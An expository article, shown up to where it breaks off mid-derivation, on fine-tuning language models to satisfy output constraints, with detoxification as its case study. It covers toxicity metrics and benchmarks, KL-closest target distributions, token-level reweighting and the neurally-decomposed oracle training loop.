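# Fine-tuning language models to satisfy output constraints: detoxification as a case study

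## Language models, attributes and constraints

Attribute-controlled fine-tuning further trains a language model so that its complete outputs meet a stated criterion while the model stays fluent and useful. An attribute here is a property of a whole output, such as toxicity, politeness or formality. In detoxification, the attribute is toxicity and developers want less of it. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for controlling attributes in general and tested it only on toxicity.

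### Models, losses and distances

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the step repeats on the longer text. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product over the steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

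Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens already written. If the prompt is "The soup was too" and the model gives probability 0.4 to "hot" and then 0.5 to a full stop, the output "hot." has probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a pretrained model using a smaller corpus chosen for a particular purpose. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the training text. A token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, and raising its probability to 0.5 reduces this to 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the model to imitate the corpus, whether the text is kind or abusive.

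Two further quantities recur throughout the subject. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose $p$ gives the next word "friend" probability 0.9 and "fool" probability 0.1, while $q$ gives each 0.5. Then $D_{KL}(q \| p)$ is 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and $D_{KL}(p \| q)$ is 0.37, so the divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

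Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on that text, the same as a model that gives each of them 1/4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, and researchers use it as a rough proxy for fluency. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) and *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) both measure the detoxified model's perplexity on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, to test whether the model can still predict human prose. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead uses a separate model, LLaMA2-7B, to compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's output. A model that repeats one bland phrase can score well on this second measure, and the paper also counts distinct words and word sequences to check diversity.

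### The oracle and the constraint

To train for an attribute, someone first has to say when an output has it. Meng and colleagues do this with an oracle, a function $C(x, y)$ that takes a prompt and a finished output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The oracle can be a rule, a classifier or a mixture. In one of their experiments a classifier scored each text for toxicity between 0 and 1, and any output above 0.1 counted as a failure. The constraint on the fine-tuned model is then

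$$\text{for every prompt } x: \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}[C(x, y)] \ge \delta$$

Since $C$ is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that an output passes. With $\delta = 0.95$, at least 95% of the outputs to any given prompt must pass. With $\delta = 1$, which Meng and colleagues used in all their experiments, every output must pass. A standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so training can approach $\delta = 1 $ but cannot reach it. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every prompt. A model that always passes on 99 prompts and always fails on the hundredth violates it, despite an overall pass rate of 99%. Constraints on the overall average or on the worst cases are different conditions.

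The condition is easy to state but hard to train for, because cross-entropy has a separate term for every token, while the oracle returns a single verdict after the last one. For example, the oracle would reject "I have read your letter twice and I think you are an idiot" but accept the same sentence with "optimist" in place of "idiot". Lowering the probability of all thirteen words equally would teach the model to avoid harmless words such as "letter" and "twice". Lowering the probability of only the last word would leave the model just as likely to produce "you are an", after which an insult may already be a likely continuation.

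Computing the pass rate exactly is infeasible because the oracle would have to label every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{144}$ possible outputs of 32 tokens. The oracle is also a black box, so it provides no gradient for gradient descent.

Meng and colleagues wanted a model whose outputs pass the oracle with high probability (attribute control) and which performs about as well as the original on utility benchmarks. They also wanted training to be about as efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. Each aim is easy to meet if the others are ignored. For example, a model that gives the same polite reply to every prompt has excellent attribute control but would do poorly on utility benchmarks.

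### Why toxicity became the test case

Toxicity is one of many attributes that matter to anyone who deploys a model publicly. It stands out mostly for practical reasons, because it has an automatic scorer and large public sets of prompts. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) combined the two and showed that language models can produce toxic text even from harmless prompts. With 25 continuations sampled for each non-toxic prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the prompts, and GPT-3 for 50%.

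They scored texts with Google's Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to be toxic. Perspective defines a toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. The score does not measure how often harm occurs, and whether it matches human judgement has to be checked separately. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) ran the same automatic test for consistency with earlier work but took human ratings as its main target.

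Gehman and colleagues took the prompts from a large collection of English web pages. They scored its sentences with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first halves became the 100,000 prompts, which average about 12 tokens; some 22,000 of them are toxic themselves. The second halves score higher for toxicity on average (0.38 against 0.29). This fits the remark in *GLaM* (2021) that toxicity in this dataset tends to come late in the sentence, so the example with the insult at the end is realistic.

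ToxiGen, the other common source of prompts, covers abuse without swearwords. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, gave GPT-3 lists of example sentences about each of 13 minority groups and collected the similar sentences it produced. The dataset has 274,186 statements, about half toxic and half benign, and 98.2% of them contain no profanity or slurs. They built it to train better classifiers, and its use as a source of prompts came later. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, still list it as a classification dataset.

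In a standard test, the model writes short continuations of prompts from one of these sets, and the continuations are scored for toxicity. Meng and colleagues used 5,000 prompts from each set and continuations of 32 tokens. For RealToxicityPrompts they reported the average Perspective score, and for ToxiGen the percentage of continuations that the dataset's own classifier labelled toxic. Their untreated model, Llama-7B, scored 0.315 on RealToxicityPrompts and 23.0% on ToxiGen. The two results are not comparable because the first is a mean score and the second is a share of texts.

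Perspective API, the scorer in this recipe, will go out of service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a problem of measurement infrastructure for the whole field. Several 2026 papers, including *Detoxification for LLM* and *Projecting Out the Malice*, already score with Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

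### Three toxicity metrics

A test that samples several continuations per prompt can combine their scores into a single figure in more than one way. Let $s_{p,k}$ be the score of the $k$-th of $K$ continuations of prompt $p$, and let $|P|$ be the number of prompts.

- Average toxicity is the mean of all the scores: $\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_p \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_{p,k}$.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages those: $\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_p \max_k s_{p,k}$.
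- Toxicity rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at or above a threshold, nearly always 0.5. Many papers call it toxicity probability.

These can rank models in quite different orders. Take three imaginary models, two prompts and four continuations per prompt:

| Model | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Average toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
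| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.75 | **0.25** | 0.80 | 100% |
| B | 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.33 | **0.38** | 50% |
| C | 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.43 | **0%** |

Each model is the best on one metric. Model A's outputs are nearly always clean but occasionally very toxic, while model C's are always mildly toxic but never exceed the toxicity threshold. Which model is preferable depends on the use, and readers can't judge this for themselves if a paper reports only one metric.

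Average toxicity and toxicity rate can also rank real models differently. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested 62 models on prompts in 17 languages, with ten continuations per prompt. In the languages with the most training data, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher average toxicity than the multilingual model bloomz-7b1 (0.197 against 0.182) but a lower toxicity rate (26.4% against 34.2%). Such reversals may be the exception, since Jain and colleagues found similar trends across the metrics overall. They also suspected that the bloomz models had low averages partly because their completions were short and poor. Completions from the smallest bloomz model averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

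The number of continuations matters just as much, because the maximum toxicity can only rise as more are sampled. Gehman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without a prompt and measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Among current protocols, *Detoxification for LLM* keeps the original 25 samples, while *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) uses three, drawn at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them nearly alike. Continuation lengths also vary, from 10 tokens in *Projecting Out the Malice* to as many as 512 in the work of Jain and colleagues. Figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, even when the metric has the same name.

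The same arithmetic connects the toxicity rate with $\delta$. Suppose that 98% of a model's continuations pass for every prompt, and that the oracle uses the same threshold as the test. The chance of at least one failure in 25 independent samples is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%, so a model can satisfy the constraint at $\delta = 0.98$ and still have a toxicity rate of about 40%. With three samples per prompt, the rate would be about 6%. The metric also separates models poorly when rates approach 100%. On a set of toxic prompts, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 98.4% for Gemma 7B and 99.5% for Mistral 7B, a difference too small to tell us much about either model.

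### Origins in constraint-driven learning

Training a model against a judgment of its whole output predates large language models. In *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007) wanted to identify the author, title, date and other fields of bibliographic citations with very little labelled data. A simple statistical tagger trained on 30 labelled citations split the title of a thesis on the C programming language into pieces and labelled "C" as the editor. The same model labelled the citation correctly when it had to follow one rule, that a new field can begin only after a punctuation mark.

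Chang and colleagues wrote each such rule as a function that maps an input and an output to 0 or 1, the same form as the oracle. Their algorithm uses the model and the rules together to label a pool of unlabelled text, retrains the model on those labels, and repeats. The rules affect the model only through the examples it learns from.

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, put this on a more general footing. Their running example is a part-of-speech tagger that should find at least one verb in every sentence. No parameter of the tagger corresponds to that requirement, and building it in would mean that the choice at each position had to depend on whether a verb occurs anywhere else. They constrained the distribution over outputs instead. Let $Q$ be the set of all distributions over taggings whose expected number of verbs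 is at least one. Training then penalises the model by its KL divergence from the nearest member of that set:

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \min_{q \in Q} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The requirement holds only in expectation, so a tagger that found two verbs half the time and none the other half would satisfy it. With a 0-or-1 oracle and $\delta = 1$, every output must satisfy the constraint, because any failure would bring the average below 1. Ganchev and colleagues also showed that constraint-driven learning approximates their own scheme by putting all the probability on a single best labelling instead of spreading it over many.

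Meng and colleagues kept the set $Q$ and replaced the count of verbs with the oracle. Like the tagger, a language model with seven billion weights has no weight that stands for its constraint, in this case "not toxic". The efficient algorithm of Ganchev and colleagues, however, needs a constraint that is a sum of local parts, such as a count of verbs, where each word adds one or zero. A verdict on the toxicity of a finished text can't be broken up this way, so any method for language models has to estimate, partway through a sentence, what that verdict is likely to be.

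## The closest distribution that satisfies the constraint

Countless distributions satisfy the constraint, including the one that puts all its probability on a single polite reply. Posterior regularisation chooses among them by closeness to the original model $p$. The target distribution $q^*$ solves

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q:\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[C(x,y)] \ge \delta} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Closeness to $p$ is a proxy for quality here because open-ended text has no reference answers to compare with. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) notes that fluency is therefore judged against the pretrained model.

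### Deriving the target distribution

Fix a prompt $x$, and let the satisfaction probability $R(x)$ be the chance that an output of the original model passes the oracle. Any candidate $q$ consists of a pass rate $s$, a distribution $q_1$ over passing outputs and a distribution $q_0$ over failing ones. The original model splits in the same way into $R(x)$, $p_1$ and $p_0$. Writing $R$ for $R(x)$, the divergence then separates into

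$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \left[ s \ln\frac{s}{R} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-R} \right] + s\, D_{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, p_1) + (1-s)\, D_{KL}(q_0 \,\|\, p_0)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so the last two terms reach their minimum of zero when $q_1 = p_1$ and $q_0 = p_0$. The target therefore keeps the original model's relative probabilities within each group. For example, if one acceptable reply was twice as probable as another under the original model, it still is under the target.

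The bracket depends only on $s$. It is zero at $s = R$ and grows as $s$ moves away from $R$ in either direction. If $R$ is already at least $\delta$, the best choice is to change nothing, and $q^* = p$. Otherwise the cheapest permitted pass rate is $\delta$ itself, which gives

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\delta}{R(x)}\; p(y \mid x) & \text{if } C(x,y) = 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\delta}{1-R(x)}\; p(y \mid x) & \text{if } C(x,y) = 0 \end{cases}$$

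With $R(x) = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.9$, every passing output becomes 1.29 times as likely and every failing output becomes a third as likely. With $\delta = 1$, passing outputs become 1.43 times as likely and failing ones are never generated. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gave this solution as part of a method for steering a model while it generates text. Meng and colleagues applied it to fine-tuning in 2024.

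The same solution has an exponential form:

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda C(x,y)}, \qquad e^{\lambda} = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{1-R(x)}{R(x)}$$

The factor $e^\lambda$ is the odds of passing under the target divided by the odds under the original model. In the example, these odds are 9 to 1 and 7 to 3, so $e^\lambda$ is 3.86 and $\lambda$ is 1.35. As $\delta$ approaches 1, $\lambda$ grows without limit. Ganchev and colleagues had proved by Lagrangian duality that constraints on expected values always lead to this form, with one $\lambda$ per constraint.

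Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a shorter proof that needs no Lagrange multipliers. Take any distribution $q$ with pass rate $\delta$. The logarithm of $q^*/p$ depends on an output only through $C$, so its average is the same under $q$ as under $q^*$. It follows that

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + D_{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, so the total is smallest when $q = q^*$. Any other compliant model exceeds this minimum by its divergence from $q^*$. For example, suppose the original model writes a particular polite reply one time in a million. A model that always writes that reply diverges from the original by 13.8 nats, while the minimum needed to make every output pass at $R(x) = 0.7$ is 0.36 nats.

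The proof assumes a finite $\lambda$, so $\delta = 1$ needs a separate argument. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper about vision models, gives one that works for any all-or-nothing requirement. If a distribution contains only passing outputs, its divergence from the original model is $-\ln R(x)$ plus its divergence from the original model conditioned on passing. This sum is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the target at $\delta = 1$ is the original model conditioned on passing. It can be sampled by drawing outputs from the original model and keeping the first one that passes.

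Exponential reweighting is common outside detoxification. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses it to correct a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The corrected model is the closest to the RLHF-trained model among those with average sycophancy no higher than before RLHF. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also has an optimum of this form. If training maximises the pass rate minus $\beta$ times $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, Dymetman's result gives $\lambda = 1/\beta$.

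However, a fixed penalty weight produces different pass rates on different prompts. With $\lambda = 1.35$, a prompt that starts at a 70% pass rate reaches 90%, but one that starts at 10% reaches only 30%. A prompt that starts at 99% moves to 99.7%, although it was already above 90%. To guarantee at least 90% on every prompt without unnecessary changes, $\lambda$ has to vary by prompt. It is 4.39 for the prompt that starts at 10% and zero for the one that starts at 99%.

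### From whole outputs to single tokens

A target distribution over whole outputs must be converted into next-token probabilities before a language model can use it. The conversion requires $R(x, y_{\le i})$, the probability that the finished output will satisfy the constraint if the original model continues from the first $i$ tokens.

Consider all the outputs that begin with those $i$ tokens. A share $R(x, y_{\le i})$ of their probability belongs to passing outputs, which the target scales by $\delta/R(x)$. The target scales the rest by $(1-\delta)/(1-R(x))$. The probability of the prefix under $q^*$ is therefore

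$$q^*(y_{\le i} \mid x) = p(y_{\le i} \mid x)\left[\frac{\delta}{R(x)} R(x, y_{\le i}) + \frac{1-\delta}{1-R(x)}\bigl(1 - R(x, y_{\le i})\bigr)\right]$$

Dividing this by the probability of the prefix one token shorter gives the probability of the next token. The divisor is the same for every candidate token, so renormalising takes care of it. Multiplying the bracket by the constant $R(x)(1-R(x))$ and simplifying leaves the token rule:

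$$q^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \cdot \bigl[(\delta - R(x))\, R(x, y_{\le i}) + (1-\delta)\, R(x)\bigr]$$

At $\delta = 1$ the second term vanishes, and the rule multiplies each token's probability by the probability that the constraint will be satisfied once that token is written. In the previous section's sentence about the letter and the idiot, words such as "letter" and "twice" barely change the chance of a clean ending, so their probabilities hardly move. "An" lowers that chance slightly, so it loses some probability. "Idiot" lowers it to zero, so the target distribution gives it zero probability.

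Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is" and the original model has two possible next tokens. The token "always" has probability 0.6, and 90% of its continuations pass. The token "such" has probability 0.4, and 40% of its continuations pass. The satisfaction probability at the prompt is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.70$.

| Token | $p$ | $R$ after token | Weight, $\delta = 1$ | $q^*$, $\delta = 1$ | Weight, $\delta = 0.9$ | $q^*$, $\delta = 0.9$ |
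|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "always" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.771 | 0.25 | 0.714 |
| B, "such" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.229 | 0.15 | 0.286 |

At $\delta = 0.9$ the weight is $0.2 \times R + 0.07$, where $R$ is the value after the token. Even a token that makes failure certain keeps a weight of 0.07, because the constraint allows a tenth of the outputs to fail.

The target shifts probability from "such" to "always", even though neither word is toxic. If the original model generated everything after the first token, the pass rate at $\delta = 1$ would rise only from 70% to 79%. Most of the increase has to come from changing the probabilities of later tokens, and these need to change more after "such" than after "always".

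Ordinary constrained decoding, which software developers use to make a model produce valid JSON or another fixed format, does not look ahead in this way. At each step, it removes the tokens that the grammar forbids and renormalises the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that each such step is also a smallest-KL change, but only to the distribution of the next token. Together, these steps can change the distribution over whole outputs more than necessary. In the example, this method would leave "always" at 0.6 and "such" at 0.4, because both words are permissible, and would change the probabilities only at the insult. Every output would satisfy the constraint, but the distribution would be at least 0.43 nats from the original model, compared with 0.36 for $q^*$.

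The token rule is exact only when $R$ is exact, but in practice an auxiliary model has to estimate $R$. Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that if $\delta = 1$ and every estimate is within a factor $\kappa$ of the true value, the resulting distribution is less than $(2L+2)\ln\kappa$ nats from $q^*$, where $L$ is the output length. For 32 tokens and estimates within 10%, this bound is 6.3 nats, far more than the whole divergence in the example.

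The limit falls to $2\ln\kappa$, or 0.19 nats, if the estimates are consistent. Consistency means that the estimate before a token equals the average of the estimates after it, weighted by the token probabilities, as 0.70 is the weighted average of 0.9 and 0.4. Errors then stop accumulating with length. Actual errors may be much smaller than either limit.

### The least possible cost

Setting $s = \delta$ in the bracket above gives the smallest divergence from the original model that any compliant distribution can have:

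$$D_{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p) = \delta \ln\frac{\delta}{R(x)} + (1-\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-R(x)} \qquad \text{if } \delta > R(x)$$

It is zero if $R(x)$ is already at least $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$ it reduces to $-\ln R(x)$. Some values, in nats:

| $R(x)$ | $\delta = 0.9$ | $\delta = 0.99$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.637 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.116 | 0.309 | 0.357 |
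| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |

Sampling from the original model until an output passes takes $1/R(x)$ attempts on average, and the last column gives the natural logarithm of that number. At $R(x) = 0.1$, it takes ten attempts on average, and $\ln 10$ is about 2.30.

The KL divergence rises faster as $\delta$ increases. Its slope is $\lambda$, so at $R(x) = 0.7$ an extra percentage point adds about 0.013 nats near $\delta = 0.9$ and about 0.037 near $\delta = 0.99$. The slope is infinite at $\delta = 1$, but the divergence stays finite. It is only 0.048 nats higher when every output must pass than when 99% must.

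If the risk of a toxic phrase is constant along the text, the minimum KL divergence at $\delta = 1$ also grows in proportion to length. A model with $R(x) = 0.99$ over 32 tokens has $R(x) = 0.85$ over 512 tokens, so the minimum rises from 0.010 to 0.161 nats.

### Harmless prompts

The formula suggests that an ideal method would barely change the model on harmless prompts, though this is an inference from the mathematics and not an experimental result. At $\delta = 1$ the target moves probability $1 - R(x)$ from failing outputs to passing ones. If 99% of the outputs to a question about photosynthesis already pass, no event can gain or lose more than one percentage point of probability. The chance of a correct answer can't fall if the oracle accepts every correct answer, because each of them becomes $1/R(x)$ times as likely. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel* reaches a similar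 conclusion about constrained decoding, which changes the model little when it already puts most of its probability on valid continuations.

If this is right, any loss of knowledge or reasoning after detoxification must come from the oracle, from poor estimates of $R$ or from the training itself, rather than from the constraint. Meng and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind when an auxiliary model they had trained on ToxiGen samples gave poor guidance on Wikipedia text, so they used a different penalty for that text.

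The inference assumes that the oracle correctly identifies harmless text, but $R(x)$ is only the chance of passing the oracle, and the oracle can be wrong. Suppose it rejects any continuation that names a body part, and 60% of the continuations of a medical prompt do. $R(x)$ is then 0.4, even though all of these continuations are harmless. The ideal method moves 60% of the probability, which gives a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the original model, and teaches the model to avoid ordinary medical language. The derivation allows this because $q^*$ is ideal only relative to the oracle.

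The Perspective threshold of 0.1 that Meng and colleagues used makes such errors more likely, because even a sentence to which the classifier gives an 85% chance of being fine would fail. They acknowledge that a poor oracle may rely on superficial shortcuts and that the fine-tuned model may learn them. The inference therefore holds for prompts on which the oracle accepts nearly everything, and these need not be the prompts that people would call harmless. How often toxicity scorers make this mistake is an empirical question. Developers can check before training by sampling the original model on plainly harmless prompts and counting how many outputs pass.

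### The two orders of KL divergence

So far the divergence has been $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, with the candidate first and the original model second, but papers differ on the order. Ganchev and colleagues used the same order because, if the only permitted distribution is the one that puts all its probability on the correct labels, their penalty becomes ordinary maximum-likelihood training. In their 2022 paper, Meng and colleagues reverse the order and state the problem as minimising $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. The 2024 paper uses both orders, finding $q^*$ with $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ and then training the model $p_\theta$ with $D_{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q^*)$.

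When $\delta$ is below 1, both orders of the KL divergence give the same target. Splitting $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ into passing and failing outputs again shows that relative probabilities within each group should stay as they are and that the pass rate should be exactly $\delta$. At $\delta = 1$, every permitted $q$ gives failing outputs probability zero, so $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ contains a division by zero and is infinite for all of them. Minimizing it therefore can't identify a target. The formula in the 2022 paper is still correct, but as the solution to minimizing $D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$.

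The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters a great deal for training. At $R(x) = 0.7$, $D_{KL}(q^* \,\|\, p)$ rises from 0.116 at $\delta = 0.9$ to 0.350 at $\delta = 0.999$ and 0.357 at $\delta = 1$. At the same three values of $\delta$, $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q^*)$ is 0.154, 1.46 and infinite. Meng and colleagues trained with this second order at $\delta = 1$, so with exact values of $R$ their penalty would have been infinite for any model that could still produce a failing output, as every standard language model can.

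The penalty stays finite because the estimate of $R$ is imperfect. Suppose the next word is "friend" with probability 0.9 or "fool" with probability 0.1, and "fool" always violates the constraint. The true $R$ after "fool" is zero. If the auxiliary model estimates it at 0.01, the penalty for this word is 0.36 nats. At 0.001 it is 0.59, and at 0.0001 it is 0.82. The penalty grows as the auxiliary model improves, and a perfect one would make training impossible. The growth is slow enough that this may do little harm in practice, but the strength of the penalty still depends partly on how confident the auxiliary model is. Choosing $\delta = 0.999$ would keep the penalty finite by design.

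Meng and colleagues always put the fixed distribution in the second position because they found that training was usually unstable when the model being trained was there.

The two orders also penalise different faults. Suppose the target gives "kind" and "clever" a probability of 0.4995 each and leaves 0.001 for "fool". One imaginary model is clean but repetitive, and another is varied but sometimes rude:

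| Model | "kind" | "clever" | "fool" | $D_{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$ | $D_{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 0.95 | 0.0499 | 0.0001 | **0.50** | 0.83 |
| Rude | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.61 | **0.16** |

The repetitive model is closer to the target when the divergence takes the model as its first argument, as in the 2024 training loss, but the rude model is much closer when the target comes first. Training with the model first therefore penalizes violations heavily and lost variety lightly, which is a reason to check the diversity of a detoxified model's output as well as its toxicity score.

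An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained GPT-2 to write very positive sentences, using the order with the target first. They compared it with a model trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which Dymetman lists among the methods that amount to using the order with the model first. In 10,000 samples from the reinforcement-learning model, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times. The sentences they print from their own model each appeared once. Across 17 constraints, the reinforcement-learning model satisfied the constraint slightly more often, but its output was less varied. The two models also differed in their training algorithm and exact target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

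### Several constraints at once

Khalifa and colleagues derived the same kind of target for any number of simultaneous constraints. They describe each output by several features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$ and require each feature to have a chosen average. In one of their examples, the features are whether a text is about sports and whether it mentions a female character. An average of 1 for the first feature means that every text must be about sports, and an average of 0.5 for the second means that half the texts must mention a female character. The second requirement applies to the whole population of outputs, and any single text is acceptable either way, so no oracle could enforce it by judging texts one at a time.

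If any distribution meets all the requirements, exactly one of them is closest to the original model:

$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\, \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is permitted}]\; e^{\lambda_1 \phi_1(y) + \dots + \lambda_k \phi_k(y)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ removes outputs that no permitted distribution could contain, such as texts not about sports. With a single all-or-nothing feature, the exponential is constant and the formula reduces to $q^*$ at $\delta = 1$. Otherwise, the $\lambda$ values usually have no closed form. Khalifa and colleagues find them numerically. They draw a large sample from the original model, weight each text by its exponential factor, and adjust the $\lambda$ values until the weighted averages match the requirements.

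A small imaginary example shows why someone might want to combine a toxicity constraint with a population-level one:

| Output | Original model | No toxic outputs | No toxic outputs, half about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, about a woman | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Passes, about a man | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Fails, about a woman | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails, about a man | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Least cost in nats | 0 | 0.223 | 0.367 |

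The oracle rejects texts about women more often, so the toxicity constraint alone reduces their share from 35% to 25%. Adding the second constraint raises it to 50% and increases the divergence from the original model by 0.144 nats. Khalifa and colleagues show that, among the distributions that meet all the constraints, the one closest to the first target is always also the closest to the original model. A developer who adds a requirement later can therefore start from the existing target instead of deriving it again.

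The main test used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies, which wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. The goal was 50%. The ideal target distribution makes each biography of a woman 6.8 times as likely and each of the others about half as likely, which gives it a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the original model. After training, the share was 36.7% according to the paper's table of results and 35.6% according to its text. The target distribution meets the 50% constraint exactly in principle, and the shortfall arose in training a model to match it.

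The shortfall was larger for rarer attributes. In four further experiments, the target was biographies from a single profession, half of them about women. Sports biographies rose from 17.5% of the output to 92.9%, and science biographies from 1.2% to 74.7%. Art and business fell in between, in the same order as their starting shares. The profession constraint alone requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 1.74 nats for sports and 4.42 for science. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that targets farther from the original model are harder to reach.

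## Training the model towards that distribution

A developer could apply the token rule directly while a model generates text, but a second network would then have to run alongside the model for every token. Meng and colleagues used the target distribution as a training signal instead. The constraint ends up in the model's own weights, and developers can discard the second network after training. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy:

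$$L = -\sum_i \ln p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_i D_{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\bigr)$$

The first sum trains the model to imitate a text, and the second pulls its next-token probabilities towards $q$, an estimate of $q^*$. The developer chooses the weight $\lambda$ before training. This weight is unrelated to the exponent $\lambda$ in the formula for $q^*$.

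### One round of training

The target moves as the model learns. It is the compliant distribution closest to $p_\theta$, so every change in the weights changes it too. Meng and colleagues therefore alternate between holding the model fixed while they estimate $q$ and holding $q$ fixed while they train the model. One round goes as follows:

1. The current model writes continuations of a batch of prompts.
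2. The oracle labels each finished continuation 1 or 0.
3. The auxiliary model learns to predict that label from every prefix of the continuation.
4. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities by the auxiliary model's estimates, and renormalising, gives $q$.
5. The language model trains on the loss above, with $q$ frozen.

The next round starts from the new language model, and the auxiliary model continues from its previous weights.

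The third step uses one label per output to estimate a satisfaction probability at every token. Suppose the samples include both versions of the sentence about the letter, one ending in "idiot" and the other in "optimist". The prefix "I have read your letter" then occurs once with label 0 and once with label 1, and the prediction that minimises cross-entropy is the share of 1s, here 0.5. With enough samples, the best prediction for any prefix is its satisfaction probability $R$, so unfinished sentences don't need labels of their own.

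Meng and colleagues introduced this auxiliary model, the neurally-decomposed oracle (NADO), in 2022. It is a smaller transformer that outputs an estimate for every candidate next token at once. The penalty can therefore compare $p_\theta$ with $q$ over the whole vocabulary at each position, including insults that don't appear in the text being processed.

The 2022 version also penalised estimates that were inconsistent from one token to the next. Without this penalty, the model still used the required words on CommonGen, a task that asks for a sentence containing a given set of words, but the quality of its text was less robust to long training. The auxiliary loss in the 2024 paper is cross-entropy alone, so it doesn't directly enforce the consistency that stops errors from accumulating with length.

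### What the penalty punishes

With $\delta = 1$ and consistent estimates, $q$ gives each token its original probability times $R(x, y_{\le i}) / R(x, y_{<i})$. The original probabilities cancel inside the logarithm, so one step costs

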